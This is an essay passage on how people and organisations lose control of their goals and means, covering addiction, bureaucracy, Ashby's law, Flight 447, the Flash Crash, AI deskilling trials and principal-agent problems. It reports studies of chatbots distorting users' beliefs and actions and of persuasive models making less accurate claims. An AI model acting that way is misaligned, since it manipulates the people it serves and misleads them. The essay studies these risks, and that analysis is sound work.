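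Channel 4 News asked *Do we really need a government?* on Belgium's 461st day without a new one. It was a fair question, since the economy was growing and the country still functioned. Belgium was running largely on goals that earlier governments had chosen. Every party had plenty of goals of its own, but the country had no way to choose between them. The loss was confined to the federal level, because the regional governments kept their full powers. The European Commission supplied some of the missing goals by asking for measures to reduce the deficit, and rising borrowing costs helped to push the parties into a coalition.

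The new government soon made decisions on pensions, nuclear power and the constitution, so the loss was temporary, but it still had consequences. Brans and colleagues report that in May 2013 Belgium narrowly escaped a European fine for doing too little about its public finances.

### Addiction and gambling

People with an addiction can set goals, and they often achieve them with some ingenuity. Someone addicted to heroin may find the money, a dealer and a private place every day. But the goal of getting the drug ruins their other goals and persists after they decide to drop it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wants not to want it. He contrasted him with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad to have it.

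Pursuing a goal can move a person further from it, as when a gambler tries to win back losses. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on red doubles the stake 18 times in 37, so a gambler loses an average of £2.70 for every £100 staked. Someone who is £500 down and tries to win it back with a hundred more bets of £20 should expect to lose another £54. They may be lucky, but the longer they keep trying, the more they can expect to lose.

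Some gamblers regain control by giving up the option to gamble. Like the government tempted to pay for flood defences, they do better if they can't change their minds. In Britain they can register with GamStop, a scheme under which licensed online gambling companies must turn them away for at least six months.

The ability to drop a goal also depends on a person's surroundings. In the 1970s the American sociologist Lee Robins followed soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about 12 per cent relapsed within three years of coming home. Their behaviour in Vietnam would have suggested that they had less control over their habit.

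### Officials who turn rules into ends

An organisation can change its goals without anyone deciding to. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) explains how this happens in a bureaucracy. An office works well only if its staff follow the rules reliably, so it rewards them for doing so with secure careers and pensions. The staff then become more attached to the rules than the work requires, and following them becomes a goal in itself. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

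His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition to a base called Little America. They explained that they couldn't count the base as American soil because that was an international question outside their authority.

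Hospital staff who keep patients in ambulances to meet a target presumably know that they are cheating, whereas Merton's officials may sincerely think they are doing their job. The officials also have a point, since a bureau that made exceptions for famous explorers might soon make them for its friends, and Merton himself says that rules protect junior staff from arbitrary superiors. This makes displaced goals hard to notice from inside an organization. The officials had lost nothing by their own standards, but the legislators had, if they meant the residence rule to select people with a real attachment to the country.

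### Feeling in control

People's own sense of control is therefore weak evidence of whether they have it. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) analyses more than 100 terms for control. It separates objective control, which people actually have, from subjective control, which they believe they have, and from their experiences of control. It also separates agents, means and ends, which helps to locate a mistaken belief. Someone in a lift can press the button to close the doors, but if the button is disconnected, the means doesn't produce the end. A gambler may know that quitting would solve their money problems but be unable to quit, so the means would work but the agent can't use it.

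*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) reports the best-known experiments on false beliefs about control. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of them. In one, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. In the other, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others all at once. Langer then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

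These results don't prove that choosing makes people feel luckier. The tickets in the first experiment showed football players, and buyers may have liked the player they chose or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to win. In the first of these, people who chose their own numbers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people who didn't. When the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes, people who chose a box sometimes thought it was more likely to contain the prize, but they had thought so before choosing and picked it for that reason.

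Clark and Wohl accept that choice alone does little, but they think other features can still contribute to a false sense of control. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, although the machine has already determined the result. Such beliefs are stronger among people with gambling problems, but they aren't always harmful. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which tends to cause panic. They panicked less if they had a dial that they thought could reduce the gas, even though the dial had no effect on it.

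AI could also encourage false beliefs about control. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI tools may make people overestimate what they can achieve, and so set goals they can't reach. That is plausible, but their example is an engineering team whose AI coding tool got worse after an update, which illustrates an unreliable tool more than inflated ambitions.

### What X's feed changed

Better evidence that AI can change people's aims comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, users could choose a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, or an algorithmic feed, which reordered the posts and added some from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation.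 The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on and the effect of turning it off.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
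| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on X's algorithm moved people's views in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no significant effect. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the exact middle to about the 55th percentile if views follow a bell curve. The measure closest to a goal was a ranking of which policy areas people want the government to deal with first. It moved 0.11 standard deviations towards a conservative agenda. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

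The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and cut news organisations' share of posts from 27 to 11 per cent. People who had turned it on began to follow conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never used the algorithm. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found that switching off the algorithm had no political effect.

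The evidence that the effects last is indirect, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The experiment instead compared two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also relied mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and X can change its algorithm at any time. Still, the random assignment is good evidence that the algorithm caused the shift, even though people wrote most of the posts and the algorithm only selected them.

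### Chatbots as advisers

A chatbot can write its own arguments and adapt them to each user. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual added little. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

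In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships. Some users seemed to send Claude's drafts of messages unchanged, and a few later said they regretted it. The study measured the potential for distortion and usually couldn't confirm that it had happened.

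Chin and colleagues cite more alarming reports of people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, including some with no history of mental illness who needed psychiatric care. Individual reports can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill without the chatbots. But whatever the cause, a person who gives up a job and a marriage to pursue a delusion has suffered a failure of goal-setting.

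There is much less evidence about organisations that let AI write their strategy. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, which is far from letting them govern. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an AI business adviser. On average, the adviser made no difference to performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The trial measured results, so it doesn't show whether owners adopted goals they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

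Chin and colleagues point out that a bad strategy's flaws can take years to appear, so people used to deferring to AI may not notice that they should stop. An organisation that has bought an expensive AI system to serve its present goals may also be reluctant to change those goals. Suppose the wholesaler's agent drafts the firm's five-year plan, and the directors approve it with a few changes of wording. The directors are still choosing the firm's goals if they could reject the plan and write a different one, but their approval means little if nobody at the firm remembers how to write one.

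### When a changed goal is a loss of control

People change one another's goals all the time, usually without taking away anyone's control. A teacher who gets a pupil interested in chemistry has changed what the pupil wants, and the pupil may always be grateful for it. So something other than the change in goals must distinguish a loss of control from ordinary persuasion.

One test, suggested by Frankfurt's example of the two addicts, is whether the person would want the new goal on reflection. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), similarly describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. The pupil passes this test and the unwilling addict fails it. But the prisoner trained by his warden would pass too, because an influence can also alter the standards people use when they reflect. Dworkin therefore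 also required that the influence not have undermined the person's ability to reflect, as hypnosis or deception might. This requirement is sensible, but people can still disagree about which influences undermine that ability.

A more practical test is whether the person could still revise the goal if given a good reason. Requiring that they be able to reverse the change completely would be too strict, because someone who has learned that smoking causes cancer can't go back to believing it's harmless. The wholesaler's directors fail the test because the founder's will prevents them from revising their goal, although on most days they might endorse selling garden tools.

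Diamond engagement rings are a good human case to try the tests on. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein recounts in *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?* (1982) how the diamond company De Beers began advertising them in Japan in 1967, when fewer than 5 per cent of engaged women received one. By 1981 about 60 per cent did. Japan was also getting richer, so the advertisements can't take all the credit. A couple who learned this history might laugh and still want the ring, which would count as endorsement. They could also buy a bicycle instead. But now that most couples buy a ring, refusing one may look mean, so reversing the goal costs more than it would have in 1967. That makes the advertising persuasion for most couples, though it put pressure on those who would rather not have joined in. (Whether a whole culture can lose control in this way is a separate question.)

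The X experiment supports much the same conclusion. A user who now cares more about immigration might be glad to have learned about it, or might be annoyed to discover how the algorithm had selected the posts. The researchers' surveys didn't establish which. Users can return to the chronological feed and unfollow any account in seconds. Their views didn't change back when they turned the algorithm off, but nobody had given them a reason to reconsider, so this doesn't show that they couldn't change their minds. On this evidence, the average shift was persuasion. It was less open than the diamond advertisements, which showed who was selling what, because the feed didn't show users what it had left out. It would be an AI-induced loss of control if users understood what the feed had done and wanted to undo its effect on them, but couldn't.

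The two tests give different results for a person with a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged. The person may endorse the new goal with complete conviction, yet no evidence from family or doctors will change their mind. Here the ability to revise is the better guide, because the delusion has damaged the judgement that endorsement depends on. Chin and colleagues suggest another way to detect such a loss, by checking whether someone's immediate goals still serve their higher ones. By this standard, a man who joins a violent group because he wants a peaceful society has lost control, even if he is pleased with his decision. Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal such losses. In the study of Claude, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement.

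## Losing the means to observe, decide and respond

A lorry driver may fail to brake because the low sun has blinded him, because he is too drunk to react to the car he can see, or because his brakes have failed. The crash may look the same each time, but the remedies differ. Chin and colleagues use drivers like these to separate the observing, deciding and responding stages of a control loop. All three drivers have a sensible goal, arriving safely, but have lost the means to achieve it.

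### How many responses a controller needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) illustrates it with a factory robot. A robot that fits four types of screw must be able to tell four situations apart and act suitably in each. If the factory adds two types, the robot must handle six. Ashby also worked out a limit on how well a controller can do if it has too few responses.

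Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a hall at a steady temperature. Without heating, the hall may be at any whole number of degrees from 9 to 20, which makes 12 possible disturbances. The heater has three settings: off, low (which adds 4 degrees) and high (which adds 8).

| Without heating | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 9 | 13 | **17** |
| 10 °C | 10 | 14 | **18** |
| 11 °C | 11 | 15 | **19** |
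| 12 °C | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| 13 °C | 13 | **17** | 21 |
| 14 °C | 14 | **18** | 22 |
| 15 °C | 15 | **19** | 23 |
| 16 °C | 16 | **20** | 24 |
| 17 °C | **17** | 21 | 25 |
| 18 °C | **18** | 22 | 26 |
| 19 °C | **19** | 23 | 27 |
| 20 °C | **20** | 24 | 28 |

The caretaker's choices, in bold, leave four outcomes, the fewest possible. Each temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can be the outcome for at most three of the 12 disturbances. Covering all 12 therefore takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. To get 20 degrees every day, the caretaker would need 12 settings.

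The other way to improve the result is to reduce the number of disturbances. If thick walls kept the unheated hall between 15 and 20 degrees, there would be only six disturbances, and a heater with three suitable settings could hold the hall to two temperatures.

Ashby's law also has a form that uses entropy, the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

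D is the disturbance, R is the response and E is the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance. If all 12 disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. The caretaker who follows the table uses the three settings equally often, so H(R) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. H(R|D) is zero because the temperature determines the setting. That leaves at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, which corresponds to four equally likely temperatures.

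A controller that can't observe gains nothing from being able to respond. If the thermometer breaks and the caretaker picks settings at random, H(R|D) rises to 1.58 bits, which cancels the benefit of having three settings. The heater still works, but the uncertainty about the hall's temperature is at least 3.58 bits, as much as if nobody had touched the controls.

Because entropy is an average, it gives little weight to rare events. A sensor that fails on one flight in 1,000 adds only about a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty, even if the failure kills everyone on board.

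A controller may also have responses that it won't use. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it could do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian airliner and landed it in Geneva early in the morning. Switzerland had fighter jets, but its air force operated only during office hours, so Italian and French jets escorted the airliner.

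### Whether a controller needs a model

In 1970 Ashby and the American engineer Roger Conant published what they called the good regulator theorem, which holds that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Chin and colleagues take it to mean that a decision-maker needs an accurate picture of what it is trying to steer. Their example of a violation is a political party that relies on a months-old poll after a scandal.

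The theorem proves less than this. Under its assumptions, the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. The caretaker could meet this standard with a card on the wall: high below 13 degrees, low from 13 to 16, off above that. This matching of temperatures to settings is all that "model" means in the theorem. The caretaker needn't know anything about how heat moves through a building.

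John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He also pointed out that a regulator that can see the whole state of the system doesn't need an internal picture of it. He proved a different version of the theorem, in which the regulator must store what it observes before it learns which of many tasks it will face. It must then keep all the information about the system that any of the tasks might require, and this stored information is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

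The party with the old poll still made a mistake, but the original theorem doesn't explain why. The ordinary explanation is enough: people have to infer what they can't see directly, and they will choose badly if they infer wrongly.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

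The co-pilots didn't connect the missing airspeed with the procedure for that fault. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. For most of the descent, the probes worked and the aircraft could still respond to its controls, but the crew didn't realise they had to lower the nose.

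The aircraft's signals made this harder to work out. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the co-pilot briefly and correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

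The automation on Flight 447 returned control to co-pilots who had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and neither had trained for it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them to deal with the rare and difficult moments.

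In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the road. Chin and colleagues note that the car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. As a result, it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, even though it had the measurements it needed. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

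### When checking turns into signing

A controller can also fail because it has too much to handle at once. In many American states, a lender that wants to repossess a home through the courts must file a sworn statement from someone who has checked the borrower's records. After the housing market collapsed, lenders had to file enormous numbers of these statements. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month (roughly one a minute, if he worked full time) without checking what was in them.

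The practice became known as robo-signing, although people did the signing. The courts had relied on the signatures as evidence that somebody had looked at the records. When the practice came to light in 2010, several large lenders suspended repossessions, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The lenders were partly to blame for failing to keep up with the volume, since they could have paid for more staff.

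Overload can begin suddenly. An office that can check 50 files a day has no backlog if 45 arrive each day, but if 55 arrive, it has 500 unread files after 100 working days. It can then hire people, turn files away or check each one less carefully. The last option is usually the cheapest and the hardest for outsiders to notice.

AI has made it much easier to send other people things to read. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 ordinary ones in less than three weeks. Its editor, Neil Clarke, thought most of the senders were following online advice about making money. The machine-written stories were bad, but somebody still had to open them. The magazine reopened the following month.

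Scientific publishing has a similar problem. By the autumn of 2025, the computer-science section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. It now considers review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. This reduces the number of papers moderators have to assess, without adding moderators, but researchers with a good survey now have to wait for a journal to review it before they can post it there.

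Peer review is under strain too. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had analysed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. Pangram judged that AI had entirely written 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews, but only 1 per cent of the papers. Such software makes mistakes, and the company has an interest in the result. But if the figures are even roughly right, AI wrote a much larger share of the reviews than of the papers. A reviewer who submits an AI-written review without reading it is doing much the same as the man at GMAC.

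Lawyers have submitted court arguments that cite cases an AI system made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred such incidents by the end of 2025. Chin and colleagues add that fake evidence is easy to produce but hard to rule out. They relate this to Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

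On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. According to the US regulators' report that September, an investment firm had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2.32 pm. These contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, were bets on the level of the share market. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

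High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. For example, if volume had doubled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would have increased its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800, even with no more real buyers. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

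The exchange disputed how much this one seller mattered, and US authorities later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he didn't intend to fill. But the regulators' account shows how a loop can fail even when each program runs as its designers intended. The seller's program measured volume, not price, so it couldn't respond to the falling price. The human overseers were far too slow, but a simple automatic rule worked. The exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

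Even a slow process can get out of control if nobody is watching it. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 rounds, and Chin and colleagues report that the real book reached that price.

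None of these programs was AI in the modern sense, but AI can extend the same problem to work that used to move at a human pace. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to carry out much of an espionage campaign, sending requests faster than human hackers could. Defenders may understand each step of such an attack and still be too late to stop it.

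### Skills that people stop using

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. Some worked on a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

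| Trial | Solved after AI help | Solved, never had help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The largest gap, found in the first trial, is the least reliable. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost far more of its weakest members. The second trial avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

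Some of the remaining gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill, because the comparison group had just spent ten minutes doing fractions unaided. In the repeated trial, participants who mostly asked for answers scored 11 points lower than on their own pretest, while the comparison group's score hardly changed. That looks more like lost skill, although these participants had chosen to use the assistant this way. Those who mostly asked for hints did about as well as people who never had help. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

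Evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the system was off, they found one in 22.4 per cent.

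The comparison wasn't randomised, and the centres got busier, from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the later period. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

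Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a prospective Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

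| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI, and their detection rate ended up about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. But three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes odds of detection up to 24 per cent lower than before, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Together, the studies are good evidence that relying on AI for answers can harm people's performance straight afterwards, but weak evidence that it erodes expertise built up over decades.

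An organisation can lose a skill when the people who have it leave. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and its workforce shrank. Chin and colleagues report that Klarna later admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. It could find new customer-service staff fairly easily, but the garden-tool wholesaler would have more trouble replacing its buyers, because only they knew its suppliers.

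People can lose a skill without losing control, provided the replacement is there when they need it. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues point out that matches have made people better at lighting fires. Matches are also cheap, and a household can keep a spare box. At the Polish centres, the AI was off on some days by design, so the doctors still needed their own skill.

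### Loss without a winner

People can lose control without anybody or anything else taking it. A driver who steals a truckload of parcels takes control of them, but when the crew of Flight 447 lost control of the plane, nobody had taken it from them. Chin and colleagues argue that AI, too, can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining any control itself.

Ashby's inequality helps to show why. The outcome becomes less predictable if the controller has fewer useful responses or the surroundings produce more disturbances, and the formula has no term for a rival. If the caretaker's heater loses its high setting, the best possible result worsens from four temperatures to eight. It worsens just as much if the heater keeps all three settings but the weather becomes twice as varied, with 24 disturbances instead of 12. AI can have either effect, by weakening people's skills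 or by flooding their surroundings. The system that highlights growths on a doctor's screen can do the first without having any power over the doctor, and the software that wrote stories for *Clarkesworld* did the second without trying to control the magazine.

Some people may still profit from a situation, but that doesn't mean they can control it. Mortgage lenders saved money by not checking documents, and AI companies earn money from the tools that produce unwanted papers.

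An off switch is of limited use against this kind of loss. Switching off the AI doesn't immediately restore a skill that its users have lost, and *Clarkesworld* couldn't switch off the AI that produced the stories it received, because other people were using it. Tests of whether a model resists its overseers wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that follows every instruction can still be used to write 500 bad stories.

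Some losses of this kind are much more serious than others. *Clarkesworld* lost control of one operational goal for a few weeks. A court that could no longer tell which evidence is real would lose far more, though no court system has yet reached that point.

### What AI changes

AI mostly extends problems that already existed. In 2010, trading programs were too fast for the people overseeing them. Robo-signers had too many documents to check, and autopilots left pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. AI brings similar speed to more kinds of work and lets one person produce as much text as it used to take an office of people to write.

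The drop in the effort needed to write may matter most, because that effort used to serve as a filter. A competent story or legal argument took days to write, so an editor or judge could take fluent prose as a sign of effort. When fluent prose takes almost no effort, they can infer much less from it, and reading faster doesn't fix that. Email caused a similar problem by removing the cost of postage for junk mail, but spam filters eventually made inboxes usable again.

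When many organisations depend on the same supplier, one fault can disrupt them all, whether or not AI is involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and AI did not cause the fault. Businesses' use of AI carries a similar risk. According to Chin and colleagues, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of firms at once.

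The strongest reason to think AI differs in kind from earlier automation is that one general-purpose tool can now observe, decide, respond and check the results. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still decides what to calculate and whether the answer looks right. An AI system can read incoming documents, judge them, write the replies and review its own work, and the same system can do this in a hospital, a court or a warehouse. When earlier machines took over a task, people elsewhere usually still practised the skill, and an employer could hire them if the machines failed. Employers may not have that option if AI takes over the same work everywhere.

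## Losing control to those who act on one's behalf

A controller that observes well and has many possible responses may still depend on others to carry them out. Company directors rely on employees to stack shelves, and education ministers rely on teachers to teach children to read. The people or programs entrusted with a task may do something other than what the controller wanted.

### The principal-agent problem

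Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It arises when an agent has different goals from the principal and knows something the principal doesn't. If they shared the same goals, the agent's extra knowledge would be useful to the principal, and if the principal could see everything, she could pay for exactly the work she wanted. When the garden-tool wholesaler hires a salesman, it can't tell beforehand whether he is any good (hidden information), and it can't see whether he visits his customers (hidden action).

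*Control in Large Organizations* divides the principal's task into choosing operating rules for members of the organisation and choosing enforcement rules that make them comply. The simplest enforcement rule is a penalty. An agent who would gain g by breaking a rule, and who would lose L if caught, has reason to obey if

p × L > g

where p is the chance of getting caught. Suppose the salesman gains £50 by inventing a visit, and his job is worth £5,000 more to him than the next best one. The wholesaler then has to check more than one visit in a hundred. But if another firm has offered him an equally good job, L is zero and no amount of checking will deter him.

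The wholesaler could pay him by results instead, but he may then neglect the work it doesn't measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for those parts can draw effort away from the rest. A flat wage may work better, even though it gives the employee less reason to try hard.

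### How control leaks out of a hierarchy

A principal can lose control even when all the agents want what she wants. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked why firms don't grow without limit, and found part of the answer in the number of people an order has to pass through. He measured control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is a at every level, and the firm has n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

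A = aⁿ⁻¹

A hierarchy with five levels has four handovers. If each subordinate carries out 90 per cent of what their superior intended, the workers carry out 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of what the chief executive intended.

Williamson based this on experiments by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or picture from one to the next. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn. Reports going up a hierarchy are distorted in the same way as orders coming down. A chief executive who takes on more departments also has less attention for each. Control can be lost in these ways even when everyone has the same goals, though conflicting goals make the loss worse.

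The model also shows when a firm becomes too large to be worth running. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, each level earns 50 per cent more than the one below, and a worker who did exactly what those at the top intended would produce goods worth twice their wage after the cost of materials.

| Workers | Handovers | Intentions carried out | Profit, in workers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 280 |
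| 10,000 | 4 | 66% | 1,360 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 59% | 450 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% | −113,600 |

The firm does best with 10,000 workers. It could give each manager 100 subordinates, leaving only two handovers. Overall control would stay at 66 per cent even if each handover preserved only 81 per cent of the superior's intentions, but each might well preserve less, because a manager with 100 subordinates has little time for any of them.

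Williamson assumed that losses accumulate and nothing corrects them. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected that effective monitoring could keep errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true of a message that travels only along the chain, but a real chief executive can write to all the staff at once, send in auditors or visit a branch. The paper also goes further than Williamson and conjectures that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders no longer have the information to work out what has gone wrong. The conjecture is supported by a computer simulation, so it depends on how well the simulation's equation describes real organisations.

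In *Inside Bureaucracy*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1967) turned similar observations into laws. He wrote that nobody can fully control a large organisation (the law of imperfect control), and that the larger it grows, the weaker the control of those at the top (the law of diminishing control). He added that the harder superiors try to control their subordinates, the harder the subordinates try to evade it. These are generalisations about how officials tend to behave, and Downs didn't measure any of them. The last is a useful warning against treating more checks as a complete remedy.

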